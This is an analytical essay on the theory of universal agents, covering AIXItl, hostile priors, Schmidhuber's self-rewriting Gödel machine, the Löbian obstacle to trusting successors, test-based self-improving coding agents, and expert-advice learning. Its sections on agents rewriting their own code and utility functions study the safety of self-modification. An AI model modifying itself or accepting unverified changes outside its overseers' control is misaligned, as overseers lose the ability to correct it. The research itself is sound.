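A forum post, *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, describes a game in which the obvious action is hard to justify. In each round, the player sees a 512-bit string x and presses either button 0, which pays nothing, or button 1, which pays a dollar. The player then sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is x. Computing x from s is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from x.

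According to the post, AIXI should usually press 1. The environments that matter most in its mixture store a string s for each round and compute x from it, which takes 256 bits per round.

AIXItl's programs receive the current x but not the current s. They can't prove that a suitable s exists, so they can't count the environments that compute the current x from such an s. They must instead use environments that store x itself, which takes 512 bits, and treat the current round as an exception. This reduces what they can claim by a factor of about 2^256.

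A smaller claim can do harm only if it affects the two buttons unequally. This can happen once the current round is an exception, because there is then also an environment in which button 0 gives the reward this round. If that environment has a shorter program in the chosen language, AIXItl may press 0. More rounds don't help, because the exception is always the current round.

One commenter objects that the hash has nothing to do with the reward, so AIXItl should do as well as it would if x and s were random noise. The poster replies that being unable to prove that x is a hash affects AIXItl in the same way as a reliable sign that it isn't one, so AIXItl would act as if it were no longer playing the same game. The reply is right that the hash game differs from one with random noise, where the shortest environments can treat all rounds alike. But reversing the reward in one round normally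 takes extra bits, so in an ordinary programming language AIXItl would probably press 1. The post makes a plausible case that experience can fail to correct a bad initial preference, but not that AIXItl usually has one.

### Hutter's reply

Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to justify their actions. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any policy finds good actions by a process completely separate from justifying them. But he adds that a program may be unable to turn its justification into a reasonable estimate of value under ξ, at least within a reasonable time.

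The first part of this reply is plausible for programs that plan. A chess program that searches ahead has reasons for its move. But these reasons usually show only that one move is better than another against a typical opponent, which gives no lower bound on either move's value under ξ. The second part is a concession about what the theorem needs, so I think the objection stands, and AIXItl may ignore the best program within its bounds.

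A good track record doesn't help such a program either. It could have proposed the best action in each of the last thousand cycles and still lose to a program with a claim of 10^−14. Methods that select programs by observed reward don't have this particular problem.

### Valid programs without a short proof

Some programs make high and valid claims but have no proof of validity that AIXItl can find. Hutter notes that the proof may not exist or may be longer than l_P.

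If the number of cycles is unlimited, we can construct a valid program whose validity cannot be proved in AIXItl's logical system. We start with a valid program and add an instruction that, in cycle k, checks whether the kth string of symbols is a proof of 0 = 1 in that system. If it is, the program claims a value of 10^100. As long as the system is consistent, this never happens and the program remains valid. But by Gödel's theorem, the system cannot prove that the program is valid, as with Hutter's algorithm M.

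AIXItl loses nothing by rejecting this program, because the original without the extra instruction behaves the same way. The earlier example of an environment with a short, slow description and a long, fast one is more serious. If AIXItl can't find a proof that the two are equivalent, a policy that runs the fast one is limited to the much lower claim.

If the last cycle is fixed, the main problem is the length of the proof. There are finitely many histories, and a computer can eventually confirm any claimed value that is below the true value. A proof can therefore go through the histories one by one, provided that every claimed value is either 0 or strictly below the true value. But with 4 actions and 16 percepts, there are about 2^60 histories of ten cycles, so such a proof would have more than 2^60 bits and the setup would take more than 2^(2^60) steps.

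Hutter's alternative, checking claims during the run, avoids many long proofs, but the check must fit within the t steps of each cycle. This is often the better choice because doubling t doubles the time per cycle, while adding a single bit to l_P doubles the setup time.

### What a hostile programming language does to AIXI

Even if all these problems were solved and AIXItl matched the true value of every program within its bounds, that value would still be an average over environments, weighted by the length of their programs in some language. An environment whose program is 50 bits long contributes only 2^−50 times the reward the agent earns in it, so the agent could earn nothing there and make up for it elsewhere in the average.

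In predicting a deterministic computable sequence, switching to another language changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Their first example is the "indifference prior", for an agent that lives for m cycles and has two actions, left and right. Every environment program in this language begins with an m-bit key that determines the cycles in which the environment swaps the two actions. All keys have the same weight, so for every environment that rewards going left in some cycle, an equally weighted one rewards going right. The agent's actions therefore make no difference to its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call the language unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

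The "dogmatic prior", which came up with the bounded mixture, works for any computable policy π. Scale rewards so that values lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs. For a small number ε, they form the new mixture

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

This is again a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so observations cannot change their relative weights, and ν's weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π earns no reward in ν, so the value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's value is above ε.

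With ε = 0.01, ν has a share of about 99 per cent, and departing from π has a value of at most 0.0099. If π has a value of 0.02, AIXI stays with it, even if another action would bring the highest possible reward in the real environment.

Leike and Hutter give several consequences:

- When the task is to predict bits, π might get only every third bit right. AIXI then does the same and earns less than random guessing would. With a horizon of one cycle, however, the threat of future punishment has no effect and AIXI succeeds.
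- In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts, AIXI can stay forever with any machine that pays something.
- Under the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, which is a policy's value under ξ from the first cycle, an AIXI built with one language can score close to the minimum when another language defines the measure. Conversely, for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some language gives it a score close to the maximum.

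One could try to exclude such languages by requiring short translations to and from a standard language. For ε = 0.01, a translator that runs ordinary programs in the dogmatic language needs at most 7 extra bits. The length of the reverse translator depends mainly on the policy π, so it is also fairly short if the dogma is simple. Leike and Hutter point out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

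### What AIXItl inherits

AIXItl's claims are lower bounds on value under ξ, so a hostile language affects them too. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, a valid program that departs from π can claim at most 0.005 · ξ(h). A valid program that follows π can claim up to 0.505 · ξ(h) times π's value, which is about 0.0101 · ξ(h) if π's value is 0.02. In that case, AIXItl has to follow π once an admitted program that does so claims more than 0.005 · ξ(h), about half the maximum. Larger bounds l, t and l_P make this more likely. With small bounds, AIXItl may depart from π, but only because no admitted program that follows π yet has a high enough claim.

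Under the indifference prior, all policies have the same true value, so programs' claims differ only in how much of that value each program can prove. AIXItl then follows the program that can prove the most value, and that program may not be good at anything else.

The choice of language matters less for the candidate policies than for ξ. If a c-bit translator converts programs from one language to another, raising l by c keeps all the old candidates in the comparison class. This multiplies computation time by 2^c and adds the time for translation. Raising l, t or l_P does not correct a bad choice of language for ξ.

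### Why Pareto optimality doesn't help

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the weights would avoid this problem, and Pareto optimality looks like a candidate. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property for any choice of language.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then some policy σ would do at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must therefore choose different actions after some history that both can reach. A "buddy environment" replays the percepts of this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses π's action and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, which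 contradicts the assumption.

The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its definition uses only one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many states, so restricting the class to environments with finitely many hidden states doesn't exclude it. AIXItl is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, including one that always goes left.

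## The Gödel machine: replacing the program when a proof says so

AIXItl finishes its search for proofs before its first action and chooses among the same programs from then on. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that keeps searching for proofs while it acts and can replace any part of its own code, including the code that does the searching. It replaces code only after proving that the change is worth more than continuing as before.

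A Gödel machine starts with software p, which has two parts. One is a policy e that interacts with the environment, such as a standard reinforcement learning program or even AIXItl. The other is a proof searcher, which runs alongside e and looks for a better program to replace p.

The machine has a single life of T steps. A step is one elementary hardware operation, much shorter than a cycle of action and percept. The designer supplies a utility function u, typically the expected sum of rewards from now until step T. Searching for proofs uses up some of these steps, so u accounts for the time spent searching, and a good plan found late yields less utility. The designer can also choose another formal goal, such as the highest reward in the worst case.

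### What the axioms describe

The proof searcher works in a formal system whose axioms cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial contents of the memory, including p itself
- the cost of computing and acting, and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the utility function u

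The program p can contain a full description of itself without an infinite regress because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can print its own code.

The machine can also add facts by observation. A special instruction reads a stretch of memory and adds a statement of its contents at a particular time step to the current proof. Percepts enter proofs this way, and so do the results of computations, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Because reading takes time and some parts of memory change during the reading, the instruction first checks whether the stretch is readable and specifies the time step in the resulting theorem. In Schmidhuber's example, a reading that starts at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555.

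### The target theorem

Schmidhuber calls the candidate replacement "switchprog". A single bit in memory, the switchbit, determines whether the machine hands control to it. The machine switches only when it has proved a target theorem of the form

u(state at step t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at step t₁ with switchbit = 0)

The left side is the expected utility of handing control to switchprog at step t₁, and the right side is the expected utility of continuing to run p, including any rewrites p would make later. The step t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and switching take time. In a relaxed version with ≥ instead of >, the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change does not lower expected utility.

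A proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the few steps the change takes, whatever the exact rewards.

### One rewrite from search to switch

In Schmidhuber's example of an easy case, pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, and the initial policy e is AIXItl, which is still in its setup phase. Suppose the machine runs for 10^12 steps, each press takes 10 steps and brings a reward of 1, and nothing else brings any reward. AIXItl's setup would take more than 2^1,000 steps. The machine's axioms include all these facts.

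1. After a billion steps, the searcher starts a short program that generates a proof. This program writes a loop that presses the lever forever and marks the loop as switchprog.
2. It builds the proof from axioms, dated observations and rules of inference. The machine provides no other way to add a line, so an invalid line cannot get in.
3. It works out the utility of switching at t₁ = 1,001,000,000. That leaves 998,999,000,000 steps, enough for 99,899,900,000 presses.
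4. It works out an upper limit on the utility of continuing. AIXItl will never reach its first action. Any later switch has to pass another check, which we assume takes at least 1,000 steps, so at most 99,899,899,900 presses would remain.
5. The first number is higher, so the last line of the proof is a target theorem. The check instruction recognises its form, confirms that t₁ is still far enough away, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the loop.

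The loop may then overwrite p, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber expects a machine to delete its searcher only in dull environments like this one. In other environments, the machine might change how it divides time between e and the search, run experiments to learn about the environment, or spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware.

Step 4 is the hard part. A crude limit is enough here because no continuation can beat pressing the lever at once. The limit would fail if a second lever gave ten times the reward but needed a code that p might work out. The proof would then have to show that p won't find the code soon enough, which often can't be predicted without running the search.

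A smaller rewrite can sometimes avoid this, for instance by pressing the first lever while the search for the code continues. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shop closes at 8:30. The agent only needs to prove that it should leave now, and it can plan the details of the route later.

### What "globally optimal" means

The machine accepts the first program that passes, even though a better one might turn up later. By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the formal system is consistent, starting switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. At step t₁, the machine either switches or continues, and continuing includes every program that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and the system would not have proved it.

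The last step, and therefore the theorem, holds only if the axioms are true of the machine and its environment. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods from false axioms, such as an axiom that a broken lever gives a reward.

"Global" also overstates the theorem, which compares a switch only with what this particular searcher would go on to do, not with all programs that exist. A mediocre program can be globally optimal even if a much better one exists, because the searcher might need more than T steps to find a proof about the better one. If the searcher never proves a target theorem, the machine runs e until the end of its life and has wasted the time it spent searching. Unlike AIXItl's theorem, which has a comparison class but an unsatisfactory measure of performance, the Gödel machine's theorem has no comparison class and guarantees only that each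 switch is better than not switching at that moment.

The target theorem covers the long-term effects of a change. A new program may later rewrite itself, or its rules for rewriting, and its utility includes all the consequences. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all "meta-levels" into one. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement raises utility as measured by the old function. It therefore can't adopt a function that assigns enormous rewards for accomplishing nothing.

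### The initial proof searcher

Hutter's M and AIXItl enumerate proofs by length. Schmidhuber instead applies Levin search to proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. The designer gives each technique w a probability P(w), which determines its share of the search time. With K possible instructions, P(w) could be K^(−length of w).

Searching through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, helps with proofs that are long but regular. Suppose the language has 64 instructions and a technique of 10 instructions writes a million-bit proof in 10^8 steps. The technique's probability is 64^−10, or 2^−60, so the search takes on the order of 2^60 · 10^8 ≈ 10^26 steps. Enumerating proofs by length could take 2^1,000,000 steps.

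Schmidhuber proves that if some technique w needs at most f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k, no matter when it starts, the searcher needs O(f(k)) steps. The bound must hold for every starting time because techniques read the machine's changing memory, so the same technique may produce different proofs at different times. The constant hidden in O(f(k)) is about 1/P(w), or 2^60 in the example, and it matters because the machine has only one lifetime. At a billion steps per second, a lifetime of 100 years contains about 3 · 10^18 steps, and the search in the example would take more than 30 million such lifetimes.

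If a rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the searcher can use OOPS, Schmidhuber's method for reusing successful techniques. If a technique that succeeds has probability P and takes t steps, the searcher finds and runs it within about 8t/P steps. Reuse can raise P considerably, but only after the first success.

### Comparison with Hutter's constructions

| | Hutter's M | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
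|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof must establish | a program is correct and meets its time bound on every input | a program never claims too much after any history | switching at one moment raises expected utility |
| When the search runs | during the computation | before the first action | throughout life, unless a rewrite stops it |
| Can the agent change its searcher? | no | no | yes |
| Guarantee | nearly as fast as every program with a proof, apart from the constants | claims at least as high as those of every admitted program | each switch is better than continuing |

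Schmidhuber argues that a fixed searcher always keeps its constant factors, typically far above 10^1,000, whereas a Gödel machine can remove them from its own code. M also has to find programs that work for every input, even if the user wants only one answer. O-notation omits AIXItl's setup time, but the agent in the lever example would spend its whole life on setup.

These are advantages of the design, but no theorem shows that a Gödel machine will ever use them. The initial searcher has to find the first improvement, and its full constant overhead applies to that search. Schmidhuber claims only that nothing in principle prevents large savings. He ends the paper with the open practical question of which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

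### Useful rewrites that have no proof

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A Gödel machine will not make a useful rewrite if the claim that the rewrite is useful is one of these statements. Schmidhuber accepts this and mentions Blum's speed-up theorem as a related limit. Another is Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any nontrivial property of the functions they compute.

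Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a machine with a limited lifetime has to judge only particular programs. This is a good reply, because the lack of a general method doesn't prevent proofs in individual cases. He also argues that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. This is less convincing, because engineers regularly replace one program with another that did better in tests, without any proof.

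A Gödel machine can use test results too, but only if its axioms connect them with future reward. Its probability axioms help with uncertainty about the environment but not with mathematical uncertainty, such as whether a new subroutine is faster on all inputs. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, even if no one has proved it, so it can't represent partial confidence in a well-tested conjecture.

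### Axioms for a real environment

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents based on logical proof must still assume a prior distribution over environments. Schmidhuber allows this assumption to be weak: the axioms may state only that the environment comes from some set M of distributions, such as all computable ones. In one of his examples, a robot that needs a litre of petrol per hour must find hidden depots. Its axioms state only that the environment is drawn from the speed prior.

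Weak axioms make target theorems hard to prove. If M contains all computable environments and a target theorem has to hold in each of them, the theorem fails for every rewrite that changes the machine's behaviour, because some environment stops all rewards at the first changed output. The axioms therefore have to weight the environments, as ξ does, and the machine's choices again depend on the language that determines the weights.

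Strong axioms allow short proofs but may be false. If an axiom states that a lever always gives a reward and the lever breaks, the machine's observations contradict its axioms, and it can prove any target theorem from the contradiction. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms largely avoid this, since an unlikely event doesn't contradict them. He also recommends probabilistic axioms for hardware, which sometimes makes errors, although a proof then shows only that its conclusion is probable.

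### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher is harder to justify than a switch to the lever loop, which never searches for another proof. If the new program searches the same formal system twice as fast, for example, it will make rewrites that the old program has never examined, and the old program has to prove that these will be good. The natural argument is that the new program makes only rewrites that it has proved good, and that whatever it proves is true.

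Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem in 2013 and called it the "Löbian obstacle". Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study it in a simplified model. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in a formal system T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and follows the fallback otherwise.

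Rewriting itself is one of the agent's possible actions. Consider a successor of the same design, which uses a formal system T′ and whose own fallback is at least as good as the old one. A designer would justify creating it as follows:

1. The successor will take either its fallback action or an action that it has proved, in T′, to be at least as good.
2. What T′ proves is true, so the successor's action will be at least as good as its fallback in both cases.
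3. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the old fallback.
4. Creating the successor is therefore at least as good as following the old fallback.

The agent has to carry out this argument inside T. For the second step, T must prove the following for every relevant statement φ:

if T′ proves φ, then φ is true

The obvious choice is T′ = T, so that the agent keeps its formal system. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules it out. It states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already knows the answer. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

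1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom. The extended system proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would hold.
3. T fails to prove φ exactly when the extended system is consistent. The extended system therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, the extended system must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "not φ" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

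If T proves that its own theorems are true, taking φ to be "0 = 1" shows that T is inconsistent. In the agent's case, φ states that a given action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. T would then prove this for every action, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy. If T is instead a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, the second step of the designer's argument is unavailable, so the agent can't use the argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

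### How far the obstacle affects Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, and this adds a second difficulty. The target theorem compares a rewrite with continuing to run the current program. If T were inconsistent, the current program might later accept any program, which could by luck be the best one. T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out this possibility. They conclude that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback.

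This conclusion is too strong for the lever example, because the loop contains no searcher whose proofs need trusting, and the limit on continuing holds even if the machine later finds the best possible program. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks one general way of justifying a rewrite, but not every rewrite.

But it blocks the justification that a Gödel machine most needs. Schmidhuber expects many rewrites to speed up or reorder the proof search, and a faster search is valuable mainly for the further rewrites it leads to. Doubling the speed of a subroutine is therefore harder to justify than his example suggests. He responds to worries about destructive later changes by saying that a proof of the first change must already cover them. This correctly describes what the proof must establish, but it doesn't explain how T can establish it.

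### The procrastination paradox

If the agent gets around the obstacle by trusting its successor without proof, it may put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait, unchanged, until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting seems safe. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

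An agent based on ZFC avoids this trap. It can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. The same weakness prevents safe rewrites, and a solution to that problem must not bring back endless delay. Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same procrastination problem.

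### Partial solutions

The simplest solution gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein found a more useful construction in 2013, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each Tₙ trusts the next one, Tₙ₊₁. The agent never runs out of systems because the indices now increase. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ holds", where a computer can check ψ for each ℓ. An example is "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons between discounted sums of rewards can take this form if the rewards and discount factors are computable. Under those conditions, the construction solves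 the problem for their simplified agent, but they did not manage to transfer their methods to Gödel machines.

Another possibility is to restrict what the agent may change. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean allowing the machine to rewrite only certain parts of its source code. This gives up the freedom to change everything, which Schmidhuber regards as the main advantage of his design.

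Changing the logic may also help. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and the paper proposes two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement of proof and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one version to the next. These results concern other kinds of agents, so they don't restore Schmidhuber's theorem for a machine that requires proofs.

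### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink worked with Schmidhuber on implementing the design in software, and they presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* at a conference in 2011. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described the construction of an actual implementation as "ongoing work". He thought that automated reasoning had become mature enough for a machine to work out when and how to change its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until agents based on large language models arrived. However, the systems that followed no longer required a proof before changing their code.

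### Replacing proofs with tests

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces the best known of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). It improves coding agents, which consist of a language model and the software around it. The DGM keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it selects some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The DGM tests the new agents and adds those that qualify to the archive. Since modifying an agent is a coding task, an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

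The archive lets the DGM follow several lines of development at once, so it doesn't depend on a single agent that improves at every step. But the DGM cannot change how it maintains the archive or selects parents, whereas a Gödel machine could rewrite these parts too. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

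Unlike the Gödel machine, the DGM does not guarantee that an accepted change raises expected utility. A test measures success on a sample of tasks, so chance affects the result. Suppose that an agent solves half of all tasks and that 20 new versions are exactly as good. On a test with 100 tasks, each version has an 18 per cent chance of scoring 55 or more. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 per cent. The version with the highest score would then look like an improvement even though it is no better than the original. Even a perfectly accurate test would measure performance only on the tasks in it, and it would not show what the agent's later modifications will do.

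The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to the Gödel machine, deals with the last of these problems. It rates an agent by the success of its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40 per cent and its descendants about 30, while agent B scores 35 and its descendants about 50. A's own score is higher, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B because B's descendants score higher than A's.

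Its designers prove that knowing the true productivity of every clade would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's test score matters and that tests can be repeated. In practice, the system has to estimate productivity from the descendants it has produced so far, so its decisions have no such guarantee.

A statistical guarantee is possible under tighter restrictions. The system in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) leaves its base model unchanged and modifies only a small add-on and the surrounding software. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test, and all tests together share a fixed error budget. For example, it could divide a budget of 5 per cent by allowing the first test an error probability of 2.5 per cent, the second 1.25 per cent, and so on. The total then stays below 5 per cent however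 many changes the system tries. However, such tests can only select among behaviours that the unchanged model can already produce.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that every self-modification should carry a proof. The proof can concern a chosen property of the system, such as never writing outside a certain part of memory. Such a property can be much easier to prove than a target theorem, because the proof doesn't have to compare the new program with everything the old one might have found later.

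## Learning from experience which program to follow

AIXItl and the Gödel machine follow a program only once they have found a proof about it. An agent can instead judge programs by their results, letting each one act for a while and increasingly following those that did well. AIXItl might ignore a strong chess program that can't justify its moves, but such a program has no disadvantage under this rule. The method comes from the theory of prediction with expert advice, which goes back to work on repeated games that James Hannan published in 1957.

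### Expert advice and regret

An expert is any strategy that recommends an action in every round, and a master algorithm decides which expert to follow. This literature usually counts losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards. The master's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert. If two weather forecasters are wrong on 20 and 40 of 100 days, and a master that switches between them is wrong on 26, the master's regret is 6. A good master algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round tends to zero.

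This is possible even against an opponent who sets the losses to harm the master, but the master then has to choose at random. If there are two experts and the master always follows the leader (the expert with the lowest total loss so far), the opponent can predict its choice and give that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After 100 rounds, the master has lost 100, while the better expert has lost at most 50.

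If the master sees every expert's loss after each round, the bound on its regret depends on the best expert only through −ln w, where w is the weight the master gave that expert at the start. The error bound for the bounded mixture is similar. The problem is harder if the master sees only the loss of the expert it followed, as in a bandit problem, where a gambler sees only the payoff of the slot machine just played. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* describes how a gambler who spends too long trying out all the machines may not play the best one often enough.

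### Why the usual regret fails against tit for tat

The weather doesn't depend on the forecast, but an opponent in a game may react to the player's moves. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The table gives the player's reward.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
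| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the opponent does. But suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a player who always cooperates earns 300, while one who always defects earns only 104, from 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others.

The usual regret measures how much more another expert would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. The player who always cooperated faced 100 cooperative moves. Defecting against them would have earned 500, which is 200 more than the player got, so the regret is 200 and grows by 2 in every round. The player who always defected has no regret, because cooperating against the same moves would have earned only 3. So an algorithm that minimises regret learns to defect and earns about a third of what it could.

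De Farias and Megiddo use this game in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* to show that minimising regret makes sense only if the player's actions don't affect the environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the usual regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the player's original moves while the player makes different ones. An algorithm can even keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad.

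### Giving one expert control for longer

De Farias and Megiddo's solution is to follow an expert for several rounds before judging it. The next table shows what two experts earn against tit for tat in a period of a given length. The first number in each cell applies if the player cooperated just before the period, and the second if the player defected.

| Length of period | Always cooperate | Always defect |
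|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 3 or 0 | 5 or 1 |
| 2 rounds | 6 or 3 | 6 or 2 |
| 3 rounds | 9 or 6 | 7 or 3 |
| 10 rounds | 30 or 27 | 14 or 10 |

When periods last three rounds or more, cooperating earns more in both cases. But no fixed length is enough for every opponent. One that cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row requires a longer period, and another might require a thousand such moves. Since the opponent's reaction time is unknown to the master, the periods have to keep growing.

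### The algorithm Follow or Explore

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, extend this idea to infinitely many experts. Their algorithm is called Follow or Explore (FoE). Each expert has a positive weight w, and the weights add up to at most 1. In step t, FoE does the following:

1. It considers only the active experts. An expert with weight w becomes active at step (1/w)^16.
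2. With probability t^(−1/4), it explores by choosing an active expert at random, in proportion to the weights. Otherwise, it follows the perturbed leader, which is explained below.
3. It gives the chosen expert control for t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, and adds up the losses.
4. If it explored, it updates its estimates of the experts' losses.

FoE must explore because it might otherwise never retry a good expert that started poorly. It explores 10 per cent of the time at step 10,000 and 1 per cent at step 100 million.

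FoE rarely tries experts with small weights, and it corrects for this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of that trial. Individual loss estimates can be far off, but they are right on average. For example, if an expert would lose 0.5 in this step and FoE tries it with probability 1/20, the estimate is 10 if the trial takes place and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 0.5.

With infinitely many experts, some weights are so small that this division could produce arbitrarily large estimates. The entry times prevent this by ensuring that every active expert at step t has a weight of at least t^(−1/16), so at most t^(1/16) experts are active. Until an expert enters, FoE records the highest possible estimated loss for it at every step.

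To follow the perturbed leader, FoE computes a score for each active expert and chooses the lowest:

score = t^(−3/4) · (estimated total loss so far) − ln w − q

FoE draws the random number q from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, separately for every expert in every step. At step 10,000, the factor t^(−3/4) is 0.001. If two experts have equal weights and their estimated losses differ by 40, the worse one still wins about 48 per cent of the time, but if the losses differ by 3,000, it wins only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The opponent therefore can't predict a close choice, and a few noisy estimates don't change FoE's choices too much.

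The periods grow very slowly, reaching two rounds at step 65,536 and three rounds at step 3^16, or about 43 million. Against tit for tat, FoE would play roughly 86 million rounds before first testing an expert for three rounds in a row. For a finite set of equally weighted experts, *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) instead uses periods of t^(1/8) rounds, which reach three rounds after about 13,000 rounds of play. A long period can produce a large loss in a single step, so faster growth would make the estimates noisier.

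### The loss bound

If each round's loss lies between 0 and 1, Poland and Hutter prove that for every expert i and every number of rounds T,

loss of FoE ≤ loss of expert i + O((1/w)^22 + (−ln w) · T^(9/10))

This holds with probability at least 1 − T^(−32/17), and also for FoE's expected loss. Dividing by T shows that the average excess loss per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/10), up to constants. The environment may be random, deterministic or hostile.

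The proof compares FoE with an imaginary version that is given the current step's estimated losses before it chooses an expert. After t steps, this version's total estimated loss exceeds the best expert's by at most (1 − ln w) · t^(3/4). When FoE follows the perturbed leader, it usually chooses the same expert as the imaginary version, because one more estimated loss rarely outweighs the random perturbation. The remaining terms in the bound account for the loss from exploring and the difference between estimated and actual losses.

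The large power of 1/w comes from the steps before expert i enters, of which there are about (1/w)^16. The highest estimated loss in one step is the length of the period divided by the probability of exploring and by the smallest active weight. Just before expert i enters, these three factors contribute 1/w, (1/w)^4 and 1/w. Multiplying the number of steps by all three factors gives (1/w)^22.

### All programs as experts

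To obtain a universal agent, Poland and Hutter turn every program into an expert with weight 2^(−length). The loss bound then implies that FoE's average loss exceeds that of any computable strategy by at most an amount that tends to zero. Unlike AIXItl, FoE needs neither fixed bounds l and t nor proofs of validity.

The halting problem makes this version uncomputable, so Poland and Hutter stop each program after C_t operations at step t, where C_t may be any growing function, such as 2^t. The resulting agent is computable, and its guarantee covers all strategies that stay within this limit. With C_t = 2^t, a single decision at step 100 could take about 10^30 operations, so a practical agent would need a much lower limit, which would exclude more programs.

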